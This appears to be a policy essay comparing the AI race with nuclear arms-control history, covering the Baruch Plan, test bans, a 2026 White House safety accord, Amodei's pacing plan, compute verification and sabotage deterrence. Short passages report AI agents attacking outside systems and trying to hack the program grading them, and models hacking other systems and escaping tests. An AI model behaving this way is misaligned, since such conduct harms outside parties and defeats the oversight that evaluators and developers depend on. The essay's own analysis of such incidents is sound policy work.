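Coxon was able to announce his resignation to an audience of 100 million people. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he accused them of "gambling with our lives" and asked for a pause. Within days, chief executives were calling for a slowdown instead, including Amodei with his proposal to pace development. AP's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports that the companies also used his post to present themselves as cautious leaders shortly before selling shares.

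Skilled AI staff can also change employers easily, while the bomb's builders had to leave the field to find another job. This mobility gives AI staff some power over their employer but less over the race, because a researcher who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI takes the same skills to a competitor.

Shares also make employees' views harder to interpret. Nearly all of Anthropic's 5,300 employees are now millionaires, according to The Week's *Anthropic*. A long pause would threaten the growth their wealth depends on, which is a reason to doubt reassurances from people who still hold the stock. But a millionaire can also afford to quit. Zvi notes in *AI #195* that Coxon has pledged to give his equity away, which makes his warning more credible than a signature that required no sacrifice.

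AI staff have shown how much power they have when they act together. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he came back, which he did within five days. Many of the employees were about to sell shares at a price that his departure had put in doubt. When Coxon resigned over safety, two of his colleagues at Anthropic publicly agreed with him.

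## Attempts at restraint and their results

Employees can resign or sign petitions, but only companies and governments can agree to slow down. The nuclear powers tried several times to reach such agreements. The limits that lasted were ones the parties could verify, and they came after both superpowers had become vulnerable to attack. In AI, companies have made voluntary promises and governments have begun to talk, but no company or government has yet signed an agreement that requires it to slow down.

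### The Baruch Plan

The first and most ambitious attempt came in March 1946, when a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its main scientific adviser, proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The advisers did not trust inspection alone, because a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, and inspectors would have to guess what its owner intended. If the authority alone could run such plants, finding one run by a country would prove a violation.

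Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added punishments that no country could veto. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs in stages, once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. In December a UN commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and it went no further.

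Zaidi and Dafoe, whose 2021 study Hatz summarises, see the years from 1944 to 1951 as a rare period in which serious people considered giving up a monopoly on a powerful weapon. They blame the Baruch Plan's failure on growing Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, stress that the Soviets saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. The order of the plan's stages supports that reading, because the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and stop its own project while the United States still had bombs. Even if the United States later gave up its bombs, it would still know how to make them.

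A fairer plan might also have failed, because Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb and was reluctant to let foreign inspectors travel around the Soviet Union.

### Stopping the tests, 1952–63

In 1952 a panel of State Department advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, proposed postponing the first full hydrogen bomb test, which was due on 1 November, three days before a presidential election. The panel wanted the next president to be able to offer Moscow a deal in which neither country would test such a bomb. The deal would have needed no inspectors, because each side could detect so large an explosion from a distance. Officials rejected the idea in October. The device was nearly ready, American troops were fighting in Korea, and nobody had asked the Soviets whether they were interested.

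Public fear of fallout after the Castle Bravo accident made a halt to testing more attractive. In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs concluded in Geneva that about 180 monitoring posts could detect explosions as small as five kilotons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that November while they negotiated a treaty. They had hurried to finish their tests before the halt, and the 116 tests that year were the most in any year until then.

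The moratorium lasted 34 months. New American data suggested that underground tests were harder to detect than the experts had thought, and the two sides could not agree on inspections. In May 1960 the Soviets shot down an American spy plane, which wrecked a summit that might have produced a treaty. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a new series of tests that included the largest nuclear explosion in history, at about 50 megatons. The United States resumed testing two weeks later, and in 1962 the two countries carried out more tests than in 1958. The moratorium had only postponed many tests, and the Soviet Union had gained a head start by preparing in secret before it ended.

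The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct communications link, and Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume tests in the atmosphere. Negotiators in Moscow then finished a treaty in less than two weeks. Earlier talks had stalled over how to verify a ban on underground tests. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and Khrushchev offered three. The negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty and banned the tests that each side could detect with its own instruments.

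Kennedy won his military chiefs' support for the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty by promising them a vigorous programme of underground testing, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Fallout dropped sharply, but the treaty did little to slow the arms build-up. The United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

### Limits on spread and on numbers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allowed the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 to keep their weapons. Other members agreed not to build one and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate towards disarmament. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Today nine countries have it, and four of them (India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea) are outside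 the treaty.

Boudreaux and colleagues argue that this treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. The superpowers also gave up little, since other countries made most of the sacrifices.

Two agreements in 1972 limited the superpowers' own weapons. One was a treaty limiting missile defences. The other froze the number of missile launchers for five years, leaving the Soviets with more launchers and the United States with more warheads and bombers. Each side used its own satellites to check the other's compliance and promised not to hide its launchers from the other's satellites. Negotiators limited launchers largely because satellites could count them. But they didn't limit how many warheads each missile could carry, so both sides added more, and the number of American strategic warheads nearly doubled within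 about ten years.

New START, the last of these treaties, dates from 2010. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each to inspect the other 18 times a year. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the Trump administration promised a "new era" of arms control with more countries but has not engaged constructively with Russia or China since. China has long refused to accept limits while its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

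### What the successes had in common

| Attempt | Balance between the main rivals | Recent scare | Way to check | Support at home | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | American monopoly | Hiroshima | Inspectors, whom Moscow refused | Weak | Failed |
| Test postponement, 1952 | United States ahead | None | Detection from a distance | Very weak | Rejected |
| Moratorium, 1958–61 | United States ahead, both vulnerable | Fallout | Disputed | Faded | Collapsed |
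| Test ban, 1963 | United States ahead, both vulnerable | Cuba | Detection from a distance | Strong | Still in force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Near parity | China's 1964 test | Inspectors | Strong | Still in force |
| 1972 agreements | Rough parity | None | Satellites | Strong | Missile defence treaty lasted until 2002 |
| New START renewal, 2026 | Parity, but China growing | None | Inspections had lapsed | Weak | Expired |

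Every successful agreement had a workable way to verify compliance and leaders who could win domestic support for it. A scare helped bring about the 1963 test ban but was not enough to produce an agreement in 1946, and the 1972 agreements came ten years after the Cuban missile crisis. Vulnerability mattered more than exact parity, since the United States still had far more missiles than the Soviet Union when it signed the test ban. Seven cases assessed with their outcomes already known are too few to prove a rule, but the pattern is still useful for judging what governments and companies have tried with AI.

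The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the present with 1945–49, when only the United States had the bomb. He thinks American models such as Anthropic's Mythos give the country a temporary monopoly on a dangerous ability, and he calls for a quick move to détente through AI arms control. His comparison suggests that this will be difficult, because the Soviet Union rejected arms control in those years. But he cites Anthropic's estimate that rivals could match Mythos in six to eighteen months, which could bring them close to parity much sooner than the four years it took with the bomb.

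### Washington's voluntary rules

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), developers can choose to give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts gave the government 90 days. Officials use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are covered, so the arrangement does not address other dangers. It also begins when a model is nearly ready and does not limit training.

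The White House invited executives to a signing ceremony in May for an AI executive order, then cancelled it after a night of lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The final order rules out any mandatory licence. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens by crediting American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation. Officials finished the detailed framework by 3 August but would not describe its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), so outsiders cannot tell what happens if a model does badly in the tests.

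The White House accord of 29 September goes further on paper. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control. Companies monitor their models during training and use, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board ensures that problems get fixed. Companies should also prevent their models from hacking into other systems, as models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently done during tests.

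Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and does not call for anyone to slow down. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Basu summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

Industry self-policing can work. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, every American nuclear utility joined an industry body that inspects its members' plants. The political scientist Andy Hall, quoted by Ferguson, says such schemes need independent experts, a penalty for staying out, enough members to prevent free-riding, and the backing of a regulator, insurer or court. The accord promises independent experts and includes most of the leading American developers. It has no penalty for leaving and no backing from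 an outside authority, although the signers accepted that turning the steps into law might make sense.

On 3 December the companies agreed on dates with the government's AI task force. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they will form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards in place, and aim to have their board committees meet by the same date. The auditors may therefore be hired a month before there are any agreed minimum standards to audit. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) explains that the task force, which Trump set up under the director of national intelligence, is also meant to make sure that America continues to lead the world in AI. If a safety measure threatened that lead, the same officials would have to decide which mattered more.

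### Talks with Beijing and at the United Nations

In September 2026 the United States and China took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 is an encouraging precedent, since the test ban followed within two months, but both leaders had by then lived through the Cuban missile crisis. American companies disclosed most of this year's AI accidents, so Beijing may see the accidents as an American problem.

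Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

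Even if Bessent's account is right, the promise would be hard to enforce. Kimball points out that governments have no agreed definition of keeping a human "in the loop" and no way to hold one another to it. An officer with two minutes to approve a machine's list of targets is in the loop but may exercise little judgment. Kimball suggests more concrete steps, such as regular reports on how armed forces use AI in nuclear operations, independent audits, and automatic "firebreaks" that would stop an AI system from taking actions that could lead to nuclear escalation.

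Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal limits on military AI, because governments are still working out what they want from it (*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, 2026). They favour confidence-building measures, such as the hotline, that reduce risk by making each side's activities more open without capping them.

Governments are moving slowly towards rules on autonomous weapons, one kind of military AI. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for them. Experts have two years to draft a text, and the conference did not decide whether it will be legally binding, the Science Diplomat reported that month. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. A rule about who must authorise an attack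 could last longer than rules about particular machines, because AI is changing so fast that those could be out of date before the draft is finished.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Companies can also promise restraint, as Anthropic did in 2023, but in February 2026 it withdrew its commitment to pause unilaterally. Its argument against stopping alone has some merit, but a pledge with no exceptions made it easy for outsiders to see when the company had broken it. The looser promise that replaced it depends on the company's own judgement of whether it is in the lead and whether the risk has materially risen. OpenAI had already given itself similar discretion in 2025, and when each company's caution depends on the others, none has to slow down first.

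Kennedy's announcement in June 1963 was also a unilateral promise, and it worked better. He gave up little by making it, because the United States had just finished a long series of tests. The Soviets could see whether he was keeping it, and it applied only as long as they also refrained from testing. A company could make a similar offer, such as delaying one training run for three months and extending the delay only if its rivals joined in, but at present those rivals could not reliably check whether it had kept its word.

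### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Seven months after the withdrawal, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that caution by individual companies was no longer enough. His first reason was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

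He also explained that he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not act independently or deceive anyone effectively. Studying them for such dangers would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Current models do have these faults, and researchers could use a pause to study them. He thought a year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

The plan has three steps:

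1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that the evaluators can check whether a company follows its own safety rules. Anthropic has started doing this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government support, since competition law can forbid rivals to agree to hold back a product.
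3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Sam Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk endorsed the plan but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public. Withholding them would protect the public from misuse of new models but would not address Amodei's first worry, because companies use unreleased models to build better ones. Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat* reports that Altman had told his staff he feared competitors would not coordinate.

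Some critics called the essay marketing for Anthropic's share sale, and others said pacing was far too weak for a technology that ought to be stopped. The sharpest reaction came from China, where the state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American "hegemony" (quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The newspaper had some grounds for this, since Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, according to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Asking China to cooperate while keeping it behind has the same weakness as the Baruch Plan.

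Western countries restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, and the two superpowers still signed arms control agreements in 1963 and 1972. Export restrictions therefore do not rule out a deal. But the comparison with AI is limited, because by 1972 the Soviet Union had as many missiles as it needed, and the treaties did not require it to accept a weaker position than the United States.

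Amodei's plan depends more on Chinese cooperation than the order of his steps suggests. He wants an extra year or two, but his rule tying any slowdown to the American lead would allow only about half a year. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China or from a longer lead. Ferguson notes that in May Anthropic called for the United States to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would be enough. A lead that large would make it safer for the United States to slow down alone, but it would also give China less reason to sign an agreement, since rivals have usually agreed to limits when they were more evenly matched.

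In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of development so that AI could not fully take over the work of improving itself, and would regulate the pace of frontier development more generally. Amodei again rejected a full stop as neither feasible nor desirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A law would solve Altman's problem of rivals who will not coordinate, at least within the United States. But Trump opposes such a law, and without his support the plan lacks the domestic backing that secured the treaties of 1963 and 1972.

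### What inspectors would have to count

Satellites can count missile silos, and inspectors can use physical measurements to tell apart weapons that look alike. Fujimoto and Benz give an example from the 1987 treaty that banned medium-range missiles. Inspectors could not distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 by looking at the outside, but the two carried different warheads, so they measured the neutrons the warheads gave off.

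An AI treaty could count chips, data centres or training runs. Chips are the obvious candidate, and each one could carry a registered number. But ordinary companies own millions of AI chips, whereas few legitimate users need any plutonium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of it as enough for a bomb.

A treaty might ban training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and typically achieves 40% of that in training, so a run of that size takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer could complete it in 100 days with 29,000 chips. That is less than 2% of the capacity of xAI's Colossus 2 site, which could finish the run in two days if it did nothing else. An inspector who counted every chip there twice, a month apart, would not detect the run.

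Satellites can find large data centres by their size, cooling equipment and power lines, but 29,000 chips need only about 40 megawatts, no more than a large factory uses. Counting data centres would therefore detect a project that needed millions of chips but could miss one near the limit. The limit would also have to fall as algorithms improve. At the estimated rate of improvement, a developer could reach the same ability two years later with between a quarter and a thirty-sixth of the original computation.

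Inspectors would therefore need to know what the chips are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a snapshot of the weights they are training. The developer would later hand over an account of the whole training run, and inspectors would rerun randomly chosen parts of the training to check whether they got the same weights the chips had recorded. If 5% of the account were false and inspectors reran 60 parts, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false part (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The method works only if inspectors know about all the chips and the owners cannot tamper with the recording.

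It would also expose the training methods that companies most want to hide. Ding, another scholar in Hatz's review, found that the United States faced a similar problem when it considered sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Countries could share simple devices fairly easily, but complex ones required close technical cooperation, which took a good deal of trust because each side risked revealing secrets.

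Inspectors could know everything about a training run and still not know whether the finished model is dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz observe that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can repeat, while AI has no comparable test for harm that has not yet happened. Researchers' methods for working out what happens inside neural networks are not yet reliable enough to settle a dispute between two hostile governments. A treaty would therefore do better to limit computation, which inspectors can measure, than dangerous abilities. The negotiators of 1972 made the same choice when they limited launchers, and both sides got around the limit by adding warheads.

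Resident evaluators are probably the most promising part of Amodei's plan. He compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but the 1987 missile treaty is a closer precedent for dealing with China. It allowed up to 30 American inspectors to live beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and as many Soviet inspectors beside an American one in Utah, and they stayed for 13 years. The inspectors monitored what left the factories but did not see the designs. AI evaluators would have to work inside the labs, and neither the American nor the Chinese government has offered to admit the other's evaluators.

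### Deterrence by sabotage

If rivals cannot agree on inspections, they might restrain each other with threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Like the Manhattan Trap argument, it warns that a state close to superintelligence would give its rivals a strong reason to attack. The three writers treat this danger as a possible source of stability. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

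A state that saw a rival seeking dominance through AI would first spy on the project. It could then secretly corrupt the training, launch a cyberattack on the data centre's power or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. If every government expected this response, none would gain by seeking dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that this deterrence already exists because data centres are easy to damage, and that governments should make it safer by agreeing on what counts as a provocation and building data centres far from cities.

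The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an obvious attack, whereas a government would have to sabotage an AI project before it succeeded. It would have to decide, from incomplete intelligence, whether a data centre was training a superintelligence or an ordinary office assistant. American analysts faced an easier question about Soviet missiles in 1958 and got it badly wrong. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect spies to provide the warning, which is plausible while AI companies remain unable to keep out foreign intelligence services. But better security, which nearly everyone recommends for other reasons, would make the warning less reliable.

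Sabotage could also start a war. Rendall and colleagues warn that after a secret cyberattack, a country might enter a crisis without knowing that its systems were already compromised, so both sides would expect to win. Keeping data centres away from cities would also not help if a rival chose a different target. Ferguson, for example, thinks China could respond to a growing American lead by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports, a step towards controlling the factories that make most advanced chips.

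Past attempts to stop a nuclear programme by force are not encouraging. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger secret programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. An AI project could recover faster if it had copied its weights to another site. Governments have also hesitated to strike. During the test ban talks of July 1963, Kennedy had his negotiator sound out Khrushchev about joint action to stop China from getting the bomb. Khrushchev was not interested, the United States did not attack, and China tested its bomb the next year. Since the United States held back against a much weaker country, a nuclear-armed one may not believe a threat to bomb its data centres.

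Supporters can reply that deterrence does not need certainty, since a company planning to spend $100 billion on a data centre might be put off by even a modest chance of losing it. Covert sabotage is also less likely than bombing to start a war. The threat of sabotage works best against open and very large projects, which inspectors could also find most easily. It may therefore be most useful as a reason for governments to accept inspections, since showing that their data centres were doing ordinary work would make a mistaken attack less likely.

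## What scholars say the comparison can prove

The plan to deter a rival's AI project by threatening sabotage adapts nuclear deterrence, and critics of this kind of borrowing say that AI is too different from the bomb. Some of their objections are strong, but most apply better to comparisons with the making of the first bomb than to comparisons with the Cold War build-up. Nuclear history can show which dangers to look for and prove that certain things are possible, but it cannot show how likely they are with AI.

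### Hatz's 43 works

Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language works linking AI with nuclear governance, then checked their reference lists for more. She included works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew on nuclear history or theory. She left out those that engaged too little with a nuclear case or made no recommendations.

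These rules give a good picture of how researchers use the comparison, but only weak evidence on whether they should use it. The rules would probably have excluded a scholar who concluded only that the bomb offers no lessons for AI.

Hatz sorts the works by the problem they address. Some study the first years of nuclear technology, when people tried to control it while it was still being developed. Others deal with rivalry between states or with international institutions. The International Atomic Energy Agency is the most popular model for an institution, though most of the works that discuss it stress that software is harder to monitor than uranium and that the agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules.

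The newest group is about safety regulation within one country and is modelled on the regulation of nuclear power stations rather than weapons. Under one proposal, AI developers would have to show that certain risks stay below a limit fixed in advance, as nuclear operators do. Another adapts nuclear liability law, which often makes the operator responsible for an accident, caps the damages and requires insurance. Such borrowing does not require the two arms races to be alike. It may also be more urgent, since LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governments should learn to govern AI at home before attempting international frameworks.

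Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It provides concepts such as deterrence and examples of failed approaches to avoid. It also makes radical proposals respectable, because serious people once proposed handing the bomb to an international authority.

She is right about concepts. Stafford and colleagues combined the security dilemma with features of commercial patent races, and their model depends on its own assumptions, not on any likeness between AI and warheads. But warnings need more similarity than she allows. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a lesson for AI only if its causes, such as Soviet fear of permanent American superiority, have counterparts today. Historical precedent can also make bad ideas respectable, as well as good ones. Nuclear history makes an international monopoly on computing sound reasonable, but it also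 gave Congress's China commission its model for a race to AGI.

### A weapon or a general-purpose technology

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that basing AI policy on the nuclear analogy is conceptually flawed, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology. Trained models are also software, and companies profit by making them widely available, so preventing their spread is harder than guarding plutonium.

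Ferguson partly answers this by noting that nuclear fission had peaceful uses too, but the bomb came first, and the first nuclear power station opened only in 1951. The world now has 436 reactors and about 28 times as many warheads. The comparison is a little unfair, because one reactor can supply a city, while a country can store hundreds of warheads in a few bunkers. But it shows that governments put weapons first when they controlled and funded a technology.

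Customers and investors pay for most AI, so there is less reason to expect the same order. The objection is therefore a strong reason not to copy nuclear controls, but a much weaker reason not to use the comparison for military AI.

### Private business

The historian Adam Tooze made a different objection in an October 2026 *Financial Times* column, cited here in its Arabic version, *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* (Tooze, 2026). He argues that AI grew out of private business, from the commercial logic of search engines and advertising, whereas the Manhattan Project was a model of government-run industrial policy. Because the people now in charge are businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest, he says, their warnings of existential risk immediately aroused suspicion.

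In a companion essay, *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) relays the point that halting AI might crash the stock market, whereas winding down the Manhattan Project would not have.

But private interests played a part in the nuclear build-up too. Matias (2026) reviews *Strange Stability*, in which the historian Benjamin Wilson found that Cold War experts advised the government, argued for arms control in public and worked for weapons-makers in private. Tooze himself notes that contractors did their best to keep the government alarmed so that the money would keep coming. But the contractors, unlike the AI companies, depended on government orders, which Congress could cancel.

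In *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Daalder treats private ownership as a reason to regulate AI rather than to drop the comparison. Regulation may be good policy, but Daalder's argument does not answer Tooze, who is describing how the race works now.

Tooze also suspects that people find the comparison comforting. He argues that people facing an uncertain future tend to choose stories that ended tolerably, and that they talk about the Manhattan Project more than about Hiroshima. Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza* ("Luck can run out") reports a similar argument from *Foreign Affairs*, that the analogy makes nuclear control look more successful than it was.

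The absence of nuclear war is weak evidence that the arms race was well managed. Seventy-seven years have passed since the Soviet Union got the bomb. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in each of those years, the chance of avoiding one throughout would have been 0.99⁷⁷, or 46%. At 0.1% a year, it would have been 93%. Avoiding war is therefore only about twice as likely when the annual risk is ten times lower.

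### No finish line and no Hiroshima

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) objects that AI is a long effort to spread useful tools through a whole society, with no endpoint like a bomb or a moon landing, and that the country with the most advanced models may not benefit most. AI Frontiers adds that the strategic value of AI rises by degrees, whereas a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even a crude weapon changes how other countries treat its owner.

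Like the AI race, the forty-year nuclear build-up had no finish line, although the race to the first bomb did. Extra warheads eventually added little because each side could already destroy the other, whereas nobody has identified a level at which extra AI capability would stop mattering.

AI has also had no public shock like Hiroshima. Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, a Russian version of the *Foreign Affairs* essay, argues that this year's incidents, in which models escaped from tests, were too remote from most people's lives to sustain political pressure for oversight. A shock may be necessary for international control, but it is not enough, since the Baruch Plan failed the year after Hiroshima.

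### Release to the public

Gibbons quotes two experts who see no nuclear counterpart to the public release of a capability that anyone can use and improve. Unlike a president who chooses the target of a missile launch, a company that releases a model cannot know what its users will do with it, and the harm may come much later.

She still finds part of the comparison useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can make a decision that eventually harms millions of people. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear-armed countries involve more than one person in the decision. AI companies could similarly limit one person's power over releases.

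The nearest nuclear parallel to publicly releasing an AI model is probably the export of civilian reactors. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada knew its customer, though, and could cut off further help, whereas a developer that publishes a model's weights can't know who will use them or cut those users off. Ferguson proposes removing this difference through a binding agreement among the companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

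### The Manhattan Project as a slogan

Gibbons wants the government to have more time to deal with the dangers of AI, and counts the "Manhattan Project" label among the neglected parts of the analogy. The label works against that goal. CAFE observes that a president who invokes the Manhattan Project implies a conflict urgent enough to justify extraordinary measures, yet the United States is not at war with China. According to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), the order that created the Genesis Mission described the task as comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition.

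The slogan has brought in little public money, since Congress has been reluctant to fund Genesis. It can have more effect where no spending is needed, as in arguments against regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces that use back several years. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. Gibbons's worry is therefore reasonable, although companies would still compete for customers if officials dropped the label.

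### Ferguson's case for the late 1950s

Ferguson takes his main parallel from the late 1950s and early 1960s, though he also likens the present to the American nuclear monopoly of 1945–49. He never says outright that the later period fits better, but his argument suggests why he starts there. By then two armed rivals were competing without any agreed limits. In 1957 Henry Kissinger, later secretary of state, argued that threatening all-out nuclear war was too dangerous to be credible. The Cuban missile crisis followed five years later. Ferguson fears a similar crisis over Taiwan, and he wants the United States and China to reach détente without going through one first.

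He pairs this with the American mafia wars of the same years, in which rival families fought over the drug trade and the FBI could not restrain them. He argues that the leading AI companies are competing for a new market with just as little supervision. The parallel is loose, because drug dealers, unlike AI companies, could not settle their disputes in court or lobby for favourable laws.

Comparing the AI race with the arms race of the late 1950s avoids several of the objections. That build-up had no fixed end point, and private contractors profited from it. Its stakes were also closer to the ones people now discuss for AI. Tooze points out that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities, but only the hydrogen bomb threatened humanity as a whole.

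The parallel is least convincing on the prospects for a deal. Ferguson acknowledges that the Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up, but he thinks China should want to talk now because it is behind and vulnerable to an American attack. The Soviet Union was also behind in 1946 and still refused, so his hope depends on China behaving differently.

### Moon landings and power stations

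Other historical comparisons lead to different predictions. Barnhart, one of the scholars in Hatz's review, uses the space race to show how prestige drives technological competition. If prestige is the main motive, we would expect countries to chase visible achievements and to spend less once one of them has won. NASA's budget peaked in 1966, and by 1975 its share of federal spending had dropped by about three-quarters. The nuclear arms race gives no reason to expect such a fall, since the build-up continued for decades after both sides had the bomb.

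Prestige helps explain why AI companies publicise their test scores and mathematical results, but it does not explain export controls, which make sense only if the technology itself is valuable. The US government has not chosen between the nuclear arms race and the space race as a comparison. According to China-US Focus, it also describes the Genesis Mission as the largest gathering of federal scientific resources since Apollo.

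The history of electricity suggests that being first matters less than spreading the technology. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors drove less than 5% of American factory machinery in 1900 and did not drive half of it until about 1920. Factory owners had to rearrange their buildings before they gained much. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby suggests that the AI race may likewise depend on which country puts AI to work across its economy. If he is right, a six-month lead is worth little, and much of the argument about how to use it is irrelevant.

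The electrical industry also became safer without a treaty. Ferguson notes that a private body, Underwriters Laboratories, certified products from the 1890s, and that building codes and insurers made its standards almost compulsory. This is encouraging for preventing ordinary AI accidents. But a small lead in AI might grow because AI could help design better AI, which electric motors could not do for motors. Chakravorti (2026) prefers the nuclear comparison to electrification for other reasons, including the need for coordination and the brinkmanship and inadequate institutions of the early nuclear years.

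Each of these histories can apply to a different part of AI. Electricity is the better guide to its use in offices and factories, and the late 1950s to its use by armed forces. Neither is enough to predict what would happen if one company or country reached superintelligence first.

### The limits of one history

One case can disprove a claim that something never happens. The test ban of 1963 shows that bitter rivals can agree on a limit and keep it, and the missile gap shows that well-informed governments can badly misjudge a rival. But a single case cannot show how often either happens. Nuclear history contains many episodes, such as the five wartime bomb projects and the successive treaties, but they are not independent. Each government knew what had happened earlier, and the same two superpowers dominated most of the events after 1945.

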